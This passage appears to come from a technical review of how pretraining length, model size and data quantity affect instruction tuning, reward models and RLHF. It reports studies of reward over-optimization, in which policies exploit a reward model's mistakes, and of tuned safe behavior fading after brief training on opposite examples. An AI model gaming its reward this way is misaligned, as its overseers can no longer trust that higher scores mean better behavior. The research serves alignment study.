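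Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect, but the effect was milder when the researchers picked the best learning rate for each tuning task. With the 30-million-parameter model, very long pretraining eventually worsened general abilities, measured by how well the model predicted web text, after tuning on four of six datasets. It worsened performance on the tuning task itself for only two.

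### A simple model of sensitivity

Springer and colleagues also proved that this can happen in a two-layer linear network with d inputs. During pretraining, the network learns features with strengths σ₁ > σ₂ > … one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning feature n lowers the pretraining loss by σₙ². But noise in one layer passes through the features stored in the other, so each new feature gives the noise another way to do damage. If γ is the typical size of the noise, feature n adds 2dγ²σₙ to the expected loss. The net change from learning it is

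(2dγ² − σₙ)σₙ.

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the first term in the brackets is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the noisy network's loss by 3, while learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Every later feature is weaker, so further pretraining only increases the noisy network's loss.

The theory assumes that the fine-tuning task uses the same features as pretraining, but at different strengths. Under the paper's approximations, if fine-tuning more than doubles the strength of an extra feature learned in pretraining, the pretraining loss ends up higher than if the model had never learned that feature. A penalty for moving far from the base model delays this harm, but the network learns the new task less well.

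In this network, tuning can adjust only the features learned in pretraining, so each extra feature should also improve the fit to the new task. The theory therefore explains a loss of general ability better than it explains OLMo-1B's lower AlpacaEval score.

### Replications and remedies

Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, tuned OLMo-1B snapshots again, on Anthropic-HH and on the Tülu data, and saw the same decline under ordinary tuning. They then made the switch from pretraining to tuning gradual. Their models trained on a mixture of the two losses,

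(1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × tuning loss,

with α rising steadily from 0 to 1. Scores now held steady or rose with pretraining length, and the best single result on Tülu came from the last snapshot. Keeping a fixed share of pretraining text in the mixture throughout tuning also helped. Both remedies take extra computation and access to pretraining text, but neither takes any extra demonstrations. That makes it hard to argue that a longer-pretrained model needs more of them.

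Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the problem to the falling learning rate. SmolLM3-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model, kept a constant rate for most of its pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Its sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the rate began to drop, then rose sharply. At the same point in pretraining, the model began to forget more after tuning. Apertus 8B, a larger open model, showed the same jump in sensitivity. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

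The final learning rate can't be the whole cause, because it was zero for all of Springer and colleagues' small models, and those pretrained longer were still more sensitive. A longer schedule includes more updates at low learning rates, which could reconcile the two findings.

Rofin and colleagues also consider a version of the capacity account, in which a small model that uses its parameters to fit the pretraining text very closely may have to lose some of that fit to learn the tuning data. They think limited capacity can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't explain why models tuned at a lower learning rate forgot less even when they reached the same loss on the tuning data.

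If lowering the learning rate during pretraining does the damage, developers could keep it constant. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters using constant and falling learning rates. They then tuned all the models on the same instruction data, trying a wide range of learning rates for each. The table shows how many points the constant-rate model scored above or below the best of the falling-rate models. The tests used before tuning were different from those used after.

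| Model and training | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, with midtraining | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with midtraining | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens and midtraining | −0.3 | +1.4 |

In all six settings, the constant-rate model was worse before tuning but better after it. The differences after tuning are small, and several are probably within the noise of a single run, but their consistency is fairly convincing. The results also show that a better base model does not always need less tuning data, since the weaker one performed better after tuning on the same demonstrations.

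Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tried to reduce the sensitivity directly. For a small move away from a well-trained base model,

increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × distance² × curvature,

where curvature measures how sharply the loss bends upward in the direction of the move. Watts and colleagues used a training method that looks for parameter settings where nearby settings also have a low loss. In models with 20 to 150 million parameters, standard pretraining again produced models that forgot more the longer it went on, and the new method greatly reduced this. When they tuned a 60-million-parameter model on code, its pretraining loss rose by 0.1 instead of 0.5, at the same loss on the code.

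They also used the method to train OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, for another 50 billion. After tuning on mathematics, the model forgot 31% less than it did with the standard recipe. This isn't fully independent support for Springer and colleagues, since the two teams overlap.

### Whether larger models are affected

Springer and colleagues did not see the decline in OLMo-7B, which they tested up to 3 trillion tokens, but the model may not have trained for long enough to show it. The decline in OLMo-1B began at around 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 per parameter, and OLMo-7B had trained on only about 430 per parameter. If the decline depends on this ratio, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach the same point at about 17 trillion tokens.

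Some released models are not far from that. Meta pretrained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. But nobody has shown that tokens per parameter is the right measure, and Rofin and colleagues' results suggest that the learning rate schedule matters too. The experiments so far stop at 8 billion parameters, and at that size Yano and colleagues tested the schedule but did not compare short and long pretraining.

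The risk therefore seems greatest for small models with very long pretraining, which could distort comparisons between model sizes. If a developer pretrains every model in a family on the same number of tokens, the smallest gets by far the most tokens per parameter. Overtraining could then cause some of its disadvantage after tuning, which a researcher might wrongly attribute entirely to size.

### The match between pretraining and tuning data

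More pretraining helps most when the pretraining text resembles the tuning task. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, pretrained a 3-billion-parameter T5 on web text in one or two languages, then tuned snapshots of it to translate from English into German, French or Romanian. They also varied the amount of translation data, so this is one of the few studies to change both pretraining length and the number of tuning examples.

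They measured the match with a score based on p, the share of the pretraining text in the source language, and q, the share in the target language:

match = pq + 0.7p + 0.8q

An equal mix of English and French scores 1 for translation between them, and English alone scores 0.7. With the equal mixes, translation quality rose steadily with more pretraining. With English alone and relatively little translation data, quality sometimes fluctuated or fell. When the translation dataset was large enough, more pretraining helped little or not at all, regardless of how well the languages matched, which is consistent with Lin and colleagues' idea of a head start.

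Isik and colleagues also found that the loss on the translation data kept improving even where the translations got worse. Zhang and colleagues' exponents come from loss, so they could overstate the savings from longer pretraining wherever the match is poor.

There is no comparable score for assistants, and Isik and colleagues call it an open question what makes pretraining data relevant to a task. Watts and colleagues found that their method made the least difference to forgetting when they tuned on Tülu 3, a set of instructions, and the most when they tuned on code and music. They suggest that Tülu 3 is closer to the web text they used for pretraining. If so, ordinary assistant data may match a general web corpus fairly well, and better than specialized data does.

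### How long tuned behavior lasts

A behavior that takes few examples to learn may also take few to undo. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, tuned models for behaviors such as giving safe replies or writing positive film reviews. They then trained the models briefly on examples of the opposite behavior and tracked how quickly the original behavior faded.

Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost the desired behavior faster at first and more slowly later. Snapshots of TinyLlama, a small model, taken at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens showed the same pattern as pretraining got longer. Models trained on more examples of the desired behavior showed more of it at first, but they lost it faster and ended up showing less of it than models trained on fewer examples.

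Ji and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to return to what the model learned in pretraining. In their theory, a model compresses all its training data together, and new data disturbs its fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. Tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, so new data disrupts tuned behavior first. But real models train on the datasets in sequence, and later ones can overwrite earlier ones, so the theory is at best a rough guide.

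The faster fading may have a simpler cause. The second round of training is also a set of demonstrations, and larger models usually learn more from a given number of them. They would therefore learn the opposite behavior faster too, even without any special tendency to return to their pretrained behavior.

Another experiment by Ji and colleagues tests the pull toward the base model more directly. They saved three versions of a model during tuning and compared how hard it was to train a later version to imitate an earlier one, and the reverse. Imitating the earlier version was easier in every case, which suggests such a pull. But the difference was larger for Llama 2 7B than for Llama 2 13B in five of nine comparisons, so the experiment shows no sign that the pull grows with model size.

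In research on forgetting, Springer and colleagues found that longer-pretrained models lose more of what they learned in pretraining, while Ji and colleagues found that such models return to it more readily. These findings are compatible if long pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any further training, so that the most recent data has the largest effect. TinyLlama is about the same size as OLMo-1B, and its snapshots cover the range of pretraining lengths in which OLMo-1B began to decline.

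Training the tuned models on unrelated text could help distinguish the two explanations. Ji and colleagues' account would look much stronger if the desired behavior still faded faster in the larger and longer-pretrained models and their answers moved back toward the base model's. If the models instead adopted the style of the new text, sensitivity would be enough to explain the results.

Forgetting does not always depend on pretraining length. When Sun and Dredze tuned OLMo-1B on tasks where the model picks a label, its scores on writing tasks fell by 61% on average. Tuning on writing tasks hardly lowered its scores on labeling tasks. The pattern was the same at every stage of pretraining, which suggests that forgetting depends heavily on which tasks the tuning data leaves out.

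### Instructions in the pretraining data

Recent base models are hard to compare mainly because many of them, including Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE, have already trained on instructions and answers. If just 1% of Olmo 3's 100 billion midtraining tokens were demonstrations averaging 500 tokens each, the model would have trained on 2 million of them, or 2,000 times as many as in LIMA.

Developers have a good reason to add specialized tuning data to pretraining, since Patil and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that it improves the final model. Their own results also support combining the two kinds of data, because mixing pretraining text into tuning helped.

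This especially affects comparisons of pretraining length, because midtraining comes last. A model that has gone through midtraining has trained on more tokens than an earlier snapshot, but it has also seen more demonstrations. If it then needs fewer tuning examples, either difference could be the reason.

The problem is most obvious in Ye and colleagues' comparison. Their 817 examples came on top of all of Alibaba's chat tuning, so 817 is the number needed to add long mathematical reasoning to a finished assistant, not to turn a base model into one.

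OLMo-1B is better evidence on this point. Sun and Dredze avoided models with several stages of pretraining. They also report that the pretraining data included none of the test datasets on which the untuned model improved. The benefit they found from longer pretraining is therefore unlikely to come from hidden demonstrations, although ordinary web pages also contain questions with answers.

Developers who pretrain their own models could measure the effect of demonstrations hidden in the pretraining data. They would pretrain two copies of a model on the same number of tokens, replace the instruction data with ordinary text in one of them, and tune both on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 demonstrations. If the copy without instruction data needed far more demonstrations to reach the same score, uncounted demonstrations in pretraining would explain much of why recent base models seem to need fewer during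 tuning.

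## Preference comparisons and reward model size

Larger reward models predict people's choices better, but extra size seems to replace fewer comparisons than demonstrations. In three early experiments, doubling the reward model's size had the same effect as using 1.2 to 3.1 times as many comparisons, while doubling a base model's size often had the same effect as using at least five times as many demonstrations. Larger reward models seem to gain less than smaller ones from additional comparisons when tested on predicting more labels of the same kind, but more when tested on recognizing correct answers in science, mathematics or code.

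### Training on comparisons

Developers usually make a reward model from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single score, r. For each comparison, training then reduces

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the reward model gives the person's choice a probability of σ(2 − 1) = 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the person had chosen the other answer, the loss would be 1.31. This way of turning score differences into probabilities is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities or the loss.

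Most studies report accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%.

### The ceiling from disagreement

People often disagree about which answer is better, which limits how accurate any reward model can be. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, paid labelers to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. Two labelers who judged the same pair agreed 72% of the time.

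The 72% agreement rate between labelers limits how often a reward model can match a single labeler's choice. Suppose a share q of labelers would choose the more popular summary in a pair. Two labelers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², and a model that always picks the more popular summary matches a single labeler with probability q. If every pair is equally hard, 72% agreement means that q is 0.83. If labelers are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the same model matches a labeler only 72% of the time. The maximum accuracy on these labels is therefore between 72% and 83%, regardless of model size or the amount of training data.

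Collecting several labels for each comparison can make the labels more reliable. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three labelers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. But with three labels per comparison, the same amount of labeling covers only a third as many comparisons, and they usually collected one label for each.

The ceiling also varies between datasets. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. If the crowdworkers agreed with one another at the same rate, the ceiling would be between 63% and 75%. It may be higher, because the roughly 320 comparisons in this check seem to have been unusually hard. Still, a large model already close to the ceiling will gain little measured accuracy from more data, even if it keeps getting better at judging answers.

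Random mistakes in the training labels do fairly little damage to a reward model's accuracy. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly reversed 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained four reward models on each. In 13 of the 16 cases, the model kept at least 90% of its usual accuracy. Because most labels still favor the better answer, the model becomes less confident but usually still ranks the answers correctly. Real disagreement among labelers is probably more harmful, because it is concentrated on hard comparisons.

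Larger models were not clearly more tolerant of these errors. The two biggest drops in accuracy were both in Llama 2 7B, which kept 79% of its accuracy on one dataset and 85% on another. A model that started at 70% accuracy and kept 79% of it would fall to about 55%, only slightly better than guessing.

### Three early experiments

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

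For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tuned GPT-3 models to search the web with a text-based browser and write answers with references, then had people compare pairs of answers. They trained the final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised reward model accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by only about 0.4. The researchers described the trends with size as noisier, and they focused on just three sizes (760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters).

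Bai and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On their helpfulness data, accuracy roughly followed

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 · log(D/(8 · 10⁴)),

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. The formula gives 72% for a model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons. If the logarithms are natural ones, doubling the model's size adds about 0.5 points and doubling the data adds about 1.0.

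The last column of the table gives an exchange rate between model size and data, which is calculated from the papers' figures because none of them reports one. If doubling the model size adds a points and doubling the data adds b points, a smaller model needs a/b extra doublings of data to match a model twice its size, or 2^(a/b) times as much data.

| Study | Gain per doubling of data | Gain per doubling of size | Data saved per doubling of size |
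|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.1 points | 1.8 points | 3.1× |
| Nakano and colleagues | 1.8 points | 0.4 points | 1.2× |
| Bai and colleagues | 1.0 points | 0.5 points | 1.4× |

The low rate in Bai and colleagues' results is probably partly due to earlier training. Before tuning on human feedback, all their reward models trained on comparisons made from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. The small models may have learned a good deal about judging answers from this training, which would leave less to gain from a larger model. D also excludes these comparisons, just as a count of tuning demonstrations excludes any in the pretraining data.

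The difference between the tasks may matter too. A model judging a summary has to understand the post and notice what is missing or wrong, which larger base models probably do better. Nakano and colleagues gave their reward models each answer with its references, and checking a claim against a quoted passage is easier than checking it from memory. Nobody has tested this explanation by training the same models on both tasks.

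The range of model sizes tested is a less convincing explanation. Nakano and colleagues' smallest model was almost five times as large as Stiennon and colleagues' smallest, so their experiments may have missed the sizes at which accuracy rises fastest. But Bai and colleagues started from a much smaller model than either and still found a small effect of size.

These rates are also imprecise, especially the one from WebGPT. If the true gain from doubling the reward model's size were 0.8 points instead of 0.4, the rate would rise from 1.2 to about 1.4. For Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, the rate could be anywhere from 2.9 to 3.4 because of rounding alone. Their data also covered only an eightfold range, so the rate is of little use for comparing models that differ in size by more than about a factor of two.

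An average can also hide irregularities in results on the summary data. When Bai and colleagues trained their own models on this data, the learning curves changed abruptly between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and they could not describe the results with a simple formula. They suggest the jump could be related to the size of the model that wrote the summaries, which had about 6 billion parameters.

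Nakano and colleagues made the same kind of measurement for demonstrations, using a separate 175-billion-parameter reward model to score the answers. A one-point lead in score means that people would prefer an answer about 73% of the time. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the score by about 0.13, and doubling the policy's size raised it by about 0.09. Both gains are small, since a lead of 0.13 corresponds to winning 53% of comparisons.

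The implied exchange rate for demonstrations is about 1.6, well below most of the rates from ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The task probably explains much of the difference. The demonstrations had to teach commands for a browser the researchers had just invented, and a larger base model would not have learned those commands in pretraining either. This fits the idea that a larger base model saves the most data when tuning brings out something it has already learned.

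### Whether size changes the gain from more data

Bai and colleagues' formula is additive, so doubling the data adds the same number of points at every model size. The researchers assumed this when they chose the formula, so the fit is not evidence for it. The averages from Stiennon and colleagues and Nakano and colleagues can't be used to test it either, because each is a single figure for all model sizes.

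Adding a term such as c · log P · log D to the formula would test the assumption that model size doesn't affect the gain from each doubling of the data. A negative c would mean that larger models gain less, and a positive c would mean that they gain more. The original learning curves may already contain enough data to estimate c.

Shen and colleagues found that larger reward models gained less accuracy from additional comparisons. They trained reward models from OPT with 350 million parameters, TinyLlama with about 1 billion, and two versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion. On all four datasets, which ranged from about 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons, the Llama 2 models gained the least from each doubling of the data. The larger models also reached most of their final accuracy with a smaller share of the data.

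This result is the opposite of what the capacity account predicts, but it is only moderate evidence about size. The three sizes come from different families, and OPT had far less pretraining than the other two. The limit that label disagreement puts on accuracy would also produce smaller gains for better models. Repeating the experiment with several sizes from one family would remove the differences between families, and testing the models on comparisons with several labels each would reduce the effect of disagreement.

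The dataset mattered at least as much as the model. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data was so redundant that 10 to 25% of it, depending on the model, was enough to reach more than 95% of the final accuracy. SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, required at least half. It also had the highest average gain per doubling of the data among the four datasets, at 2.4 to 4.7% across models. An exchange rate measured on one of these two datasets would therefore be a poor guide to the other.

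More data did not reliably improve results on RewardBench, a broader test that covers chat, reasoning and safety. Shen and colleagues report a case in which 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from Anthropic's data. The larger set may have kept improving predictions of its own labels, but that improvement did not carry over to RewardBench.

Small reward models may depend more than large ones on comparisons between answers that clearly differ in content. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on such comparisons instead of a random sample of the same size. This often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to the larger ones. A developer could therefore use somewhat less data for a small model by choosing comparisons carefully, which would narrow its disadvantage.

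Larger reward models do not seem to need fewer comparisons to start learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models of every size performed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger models did better overall but did not pass this threshold with substantially less data. Under a simple selection account, they should need fewer comparisons. The threshold might partly reflect the training recipe, since a small dataset also allows few updates to a newly added scoring layer.

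### Correct answers, preferences and style

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, extended the range to 15 million comparisons and 72 billion parameters. They took pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and treated the answer with more net votes as preferred. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one pass over the data and tested them on 12 other sets of comparisons.

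The results depended on why one answer was better than the other:

| What the model had to judge | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|
| Well-written answers with planted errors or irrelevant content | Loss fell at all three sizes |
| Correct answers in science, mathematics, code and instruction following | Loss fell on every test at 72 billion parameters, on some at 7 billion and on none at 1.5 billion |
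| Preferences of chat users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | Loss soon stopped falling, or rose, at every size |

Larger models therefore gained more from the same data on questions with correct answers. This is probably because the votes taught the models to prefer correct answers, but not enough science or programming to recognize them. A model that already has the knowledge can apply this preference to new subjects, while a small model may learn only what correct answers tend to look like.

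Loss may exaggerate the small models' failure. Suppose a model correctly ranks 56% of the pairs in a hard test. If the two scores in each pair differ by 0.5, the average loss is 0.69. If training widens every difference to 2 without changing the rankings, the loss rises to 1.01. The 7-billion-parameter model, whose loss rose on graduate-level science questions, may have become overconfident without getting any worse at choosing the right answer.

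Wang, Lin and colleagues suspected that style explained the flat results on preferences. Early in training, the models relied heavily on length. They do not describe every model with 7 billion or more parameters separately, but in one training curve on held-out forum data, early accuracy was already 82% when people had chosen the longer answer and only 57% when they had chosen the shorter one. With more training, accuracy rose steadily on the shorter choices and stayed level on the longer ones.

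The preferences used for testing often favored longer and more heavily formatted answers, so a reward model that stopped relying on style could appear to get worse. When the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on two of the three preference tests. The adjustment hardly changed the results for trained annotators, whose labels had gone through strict quality control. Even after the adjustment, more forum data brought no improvement, possibly because the forum's voters value different things from the people and models that labeled the tests.

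*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) reports that policies trained with a 32-billion-parameter reward model did better on reasoning tasks than those trained with a 9-billion-parameter one, but worse on AlignBench, a test of general assistant quality.

Wang, Lin and colleagues also tuned their reward models on three datasets of annotated comparisons, with and without the forum training. The table shows the average of their published accuracies on eight tests that have correct answers.

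| Annotated comparisons | 7 billion, no forum data | 7 billion, with forum data | 72 billion, no forum data | 72 billion, with forum data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 (HelpSteer2) | 67.3 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 74.9 |
| 100,000 (UltraFeedback) | 68.1 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 75.5 |
| 800,000 (RLHFlow) | 72.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.0 |

Without forum data, moving from the smallest dataset to the largest added 5.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8.4 for the 72-billion one. The larger model's errors also fell by a bigger share, 28% compared with 16%. Both models trained on the same three datasets, but these differ in content and labeling as well as size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dataset size. On a test of chat users' preferences, the gains were much closer, at 2.9 and 3.4 points.

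Forum votes can also replace some annotated comparisons. When added to 7,000 annotated comparisons, the votes raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter model by 2.6 points and that of the 72-billion-parameter model by 5.2. With 800,000 annotated comparisons, the gains were only 1.6 and 0.8 points. The larger model with forum data and 7,000 annotated comparisons slightly outscored the smaller one with forum data and 800,000. Using a larger model may therefore save a lot of annotation, but only for developers who can also train on 15 million free comparisons.

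The forum data was useful even when it did not resemble the test data. In a separate experiment with 800,000 comparisons, a 7-billion-parameter model predicted chat users' preferences with 62.9% accuracy when trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board and 62.8% when trained on all its boards. Mathematics posts are unlikely to have taught the model what people generally want from a chat assistant, so they more likely brought out an ability to judge answer quality that it had acquired in pretraining.

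### The best reward a dataset can buy

A reward model's accuracy matters mainly because of the answers it leads to. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured the quality of the answers selected by Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers, both to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons for training and to grade the selected answers.

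For each of 128 new prompts, a small reward model chose the best of up to 8,192 answers. Choosing from more answers with an imperfect reward model can eventually make the results worse, so the researchers recorded the highest average grade the model reached with any number of answers. This grade rose roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

The law comes from a simple model of selection. Suppose the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The best of n random answers is then about s√(2 ln n) better than average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which some share p is relevant to a new prompt, so the improvement cannot exceed

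s√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

If p is 0.01, the limit is about 3.3 standard deviations with 10,000 comparisons and 3.5 with 20,000, so doubling an already large dataset raises the limit very little.

Reward model size does not appear in this limit, but it could affect the limit through p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a rough measure of how well comparisons generalize across prompts. If a larger model doubled p, it would need half as many comparisons to reach any given limit. It would also gain slightly less from each further doubling of comparisons, because the curve flattens. Nobody has measured whether p rises with model size, and generalization in a real reward model may be too complex for p to describe.

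The √(log M) law fits the experiments closely, but a plain logarithm fits almost as well. For the smallest model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best grade and log M explained 99.0%. The two curves are hard to distinguish because the gain per doubling is constant under log M and falls by only about a quarter under √(log M) between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Both fit far better than curves proportional to M or √M.

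Aouad and colleagues fitted a curve to each model size separately and report how well the curves fit. They don't report the slopes, so their published results give neither an exchange rate nor the gain per doubling at each size. Larger models may level off sooner. When the labels had no noise, the square-root law predicted the results significantly better than the plain logarithm for the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models, while the two were tied for the smallest model. A straight line in M also fitted the 4-billion-parameter model worst, as it would if more of that model's improvement came early.

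In these runs, the number of prompts and the number of training updates grew with the number of comparisons. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest allowed 500. Some of the improvement credited to more comparisons may therefore come from more varied prompts or longer training. Spreading a fixed number of comparisons over different numbers of prompts would show how much variety matters, and whether larger reward models need less of it.

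Using a reward model as the labeler also removes human disagreement. The researchers partly addressed this by adding random noise that changed about a third of the labels, and the trend held with a slightly looser fit. But random noise around one model's scores is easier to average out than lasting differences between people's tastes. Wang, Lin and colleagues found that more data stopped helping where such differences existed.

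## Reinforcement learning on models of different sizes

When researchers train policies of different sizes against the same learned reward model, the larger policies usually improve less. When the reward comes from a program that checks answers to mathematics problems, the larger policies usually improve more, although the benefit of extra size levels off beyond about 32 billion parameters. In both cases, there is little evidence that a larger policy needs fewer prompts to make most of its improvement.

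For a policy, the data to count is prompts or problems. Every policy trained against a given reward model draws on the same comparisons.

### Gains from a fixed reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They used it to label the comparisons for training smaller reward models and to grade the final answers. They trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same small reward model. The larger policy gave better answers before and after training but improved less. The result was similar with a much larger reward model.

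They described the improvement in the stand-in's grade during reinforcement learning as

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from where it started. The grade peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls, even though the small reward model's score keeps rising. This is called over-optimization, because the policy has begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

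Both policies peaked at almost the same distance, although a larger policy might be expected to find those mistakes sooner. In the formula, this happens if α and β shrink by the same factor, which reduces the gain at every distance without moving the peak. After the same number of training steps, the larger policy had also moved less far from its starting point. Gao and colleagues suggest that extra size may only make the starting policy better at imitating the human demonstrations. They tested only two sizes, so the trend could look different over a wider range.

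Hou, Du and colleagues tested larger policies in *Does RLHF Scale?*, using GLM models with 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on tests of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science fell from 4.4 points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest. The gains also shrank as the policy grew when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, so the cause is not only that the policy was larger than its reward model.

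The largest policy had less room to improve, but that probably explains only part of the decline. The smallest policy started at about 32% on these tests, so its gain of 4.4 points removed 6.5% of its errors. The largest policy gained 1.9 points, and it would have had to start at about 71% for that gain to remove the same share of its errors, which seems too high for a 2024 model on such hard tests.

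Smaller gains for larger policies are not universal. In OpenAI's InstructGPT results, the full recipe raised the largest model's TruthfulQA score the most.

Adding prompts did not help much in these experiments. When Hou and colleagues trained on more than 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising, but scores in mathematics and programming improved quickly and then hardly moved. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell as the share of newly collected prompts rose from 10% to 20% and then 50%, and attributes this to a shortage of good prompts. Neither result compares policy sizes, so a larger policy might level off earlier or later than a small one.

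### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization uses the change in the policy's own probability of an answer as the reward. A larger policy is therefore also a larger reward model, so the effects of policy size and reward model size can't be separated.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used this method and two close relatives to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of summaries. GPT-4 judged the results. The smallest model drifted furthest from its starting point under the same penalty and began to over-optimize almost immediately. The largest model was the least prone to over-optimization. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models resisted over-optimization better.

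Training on more comparisons could also make a model worse. With a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best after a quarter of the data. Rafailov and colleagues found that the smallest model's implicit reward depended most on answer length, which suggests that it had learned a cruder measure of what people prefer.

In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), standard training on the UltraFeedback comparisons raised Llama 3 70B's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 42.8 to 48.5. Ordering the comparisons by difficulty raised it to 53.2. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained with the same ordering reached 41.2, close to the 70-billion-parameter model's starting score, so on this test the comparisons nearly made up for three doublings of model size. The researchers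 say the ordering helped slightly more at 70 billion parameters, but this does not show whether the comparisons themselves did.

An online version of the method allows a cleaner test of the effect of policy size. The policy keeps writing new pairs of answers, and a separate judge model picks the better one. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used a 4-billion-parameter judge to train Qwen3 policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes rated the results on an Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred.

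With a judge that gave its verdict immediately, the highest ratings were 1,013 for the 0.6-billion-parameter policy, 1,488 for the 4-billion one and 1,736 for the 8-billion one. The evaluator would prefer the 8-billion policy's stories to the 4-billion policy's about 81% of the time. The larger policies presumably started with higher ratings too, so these figures don't show which policy gained the most.

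With another judge, which reasoned before giving its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 steps (roughly 25,000 prompts, at 192 per step) and then got worse. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around 320 steps (61,000 prompts), and the two smallest at about 460, near the end of training. With the judge that answered immediately, the 8- and 4-billion-parameter policies peaked at nearly the same time. A larger policy may therefore learn faster from some judges and also exploit their weaknesses sooner. Each curve comes from one training run, so I would not put much weight on the exact steps.

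### Checked answers in mathematics

In mathematics, a program can check the policy's final answer against the correct one, so training doesn't need a reward model. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, by Tan, Geng and colleagues, is the widest comparison of policy sizes with this kind of reward. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 problems. The training method samples a group of answers to each problem, scores each one 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and makes answers that score above the group's average more likely.

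Their test loss L is the share of 500 held-out problems that the model gets wrong. It falls with the number of training problems D according to

log L = −k(N) · log D + E(N),

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N),

where N is model size. The slope k(N), which they call learning efficiency, rises with size but can never exceed K_max. A model with N₀ parameters has half the maximum slope. For the base models, the fit that included every size gives K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 11.5 billion.

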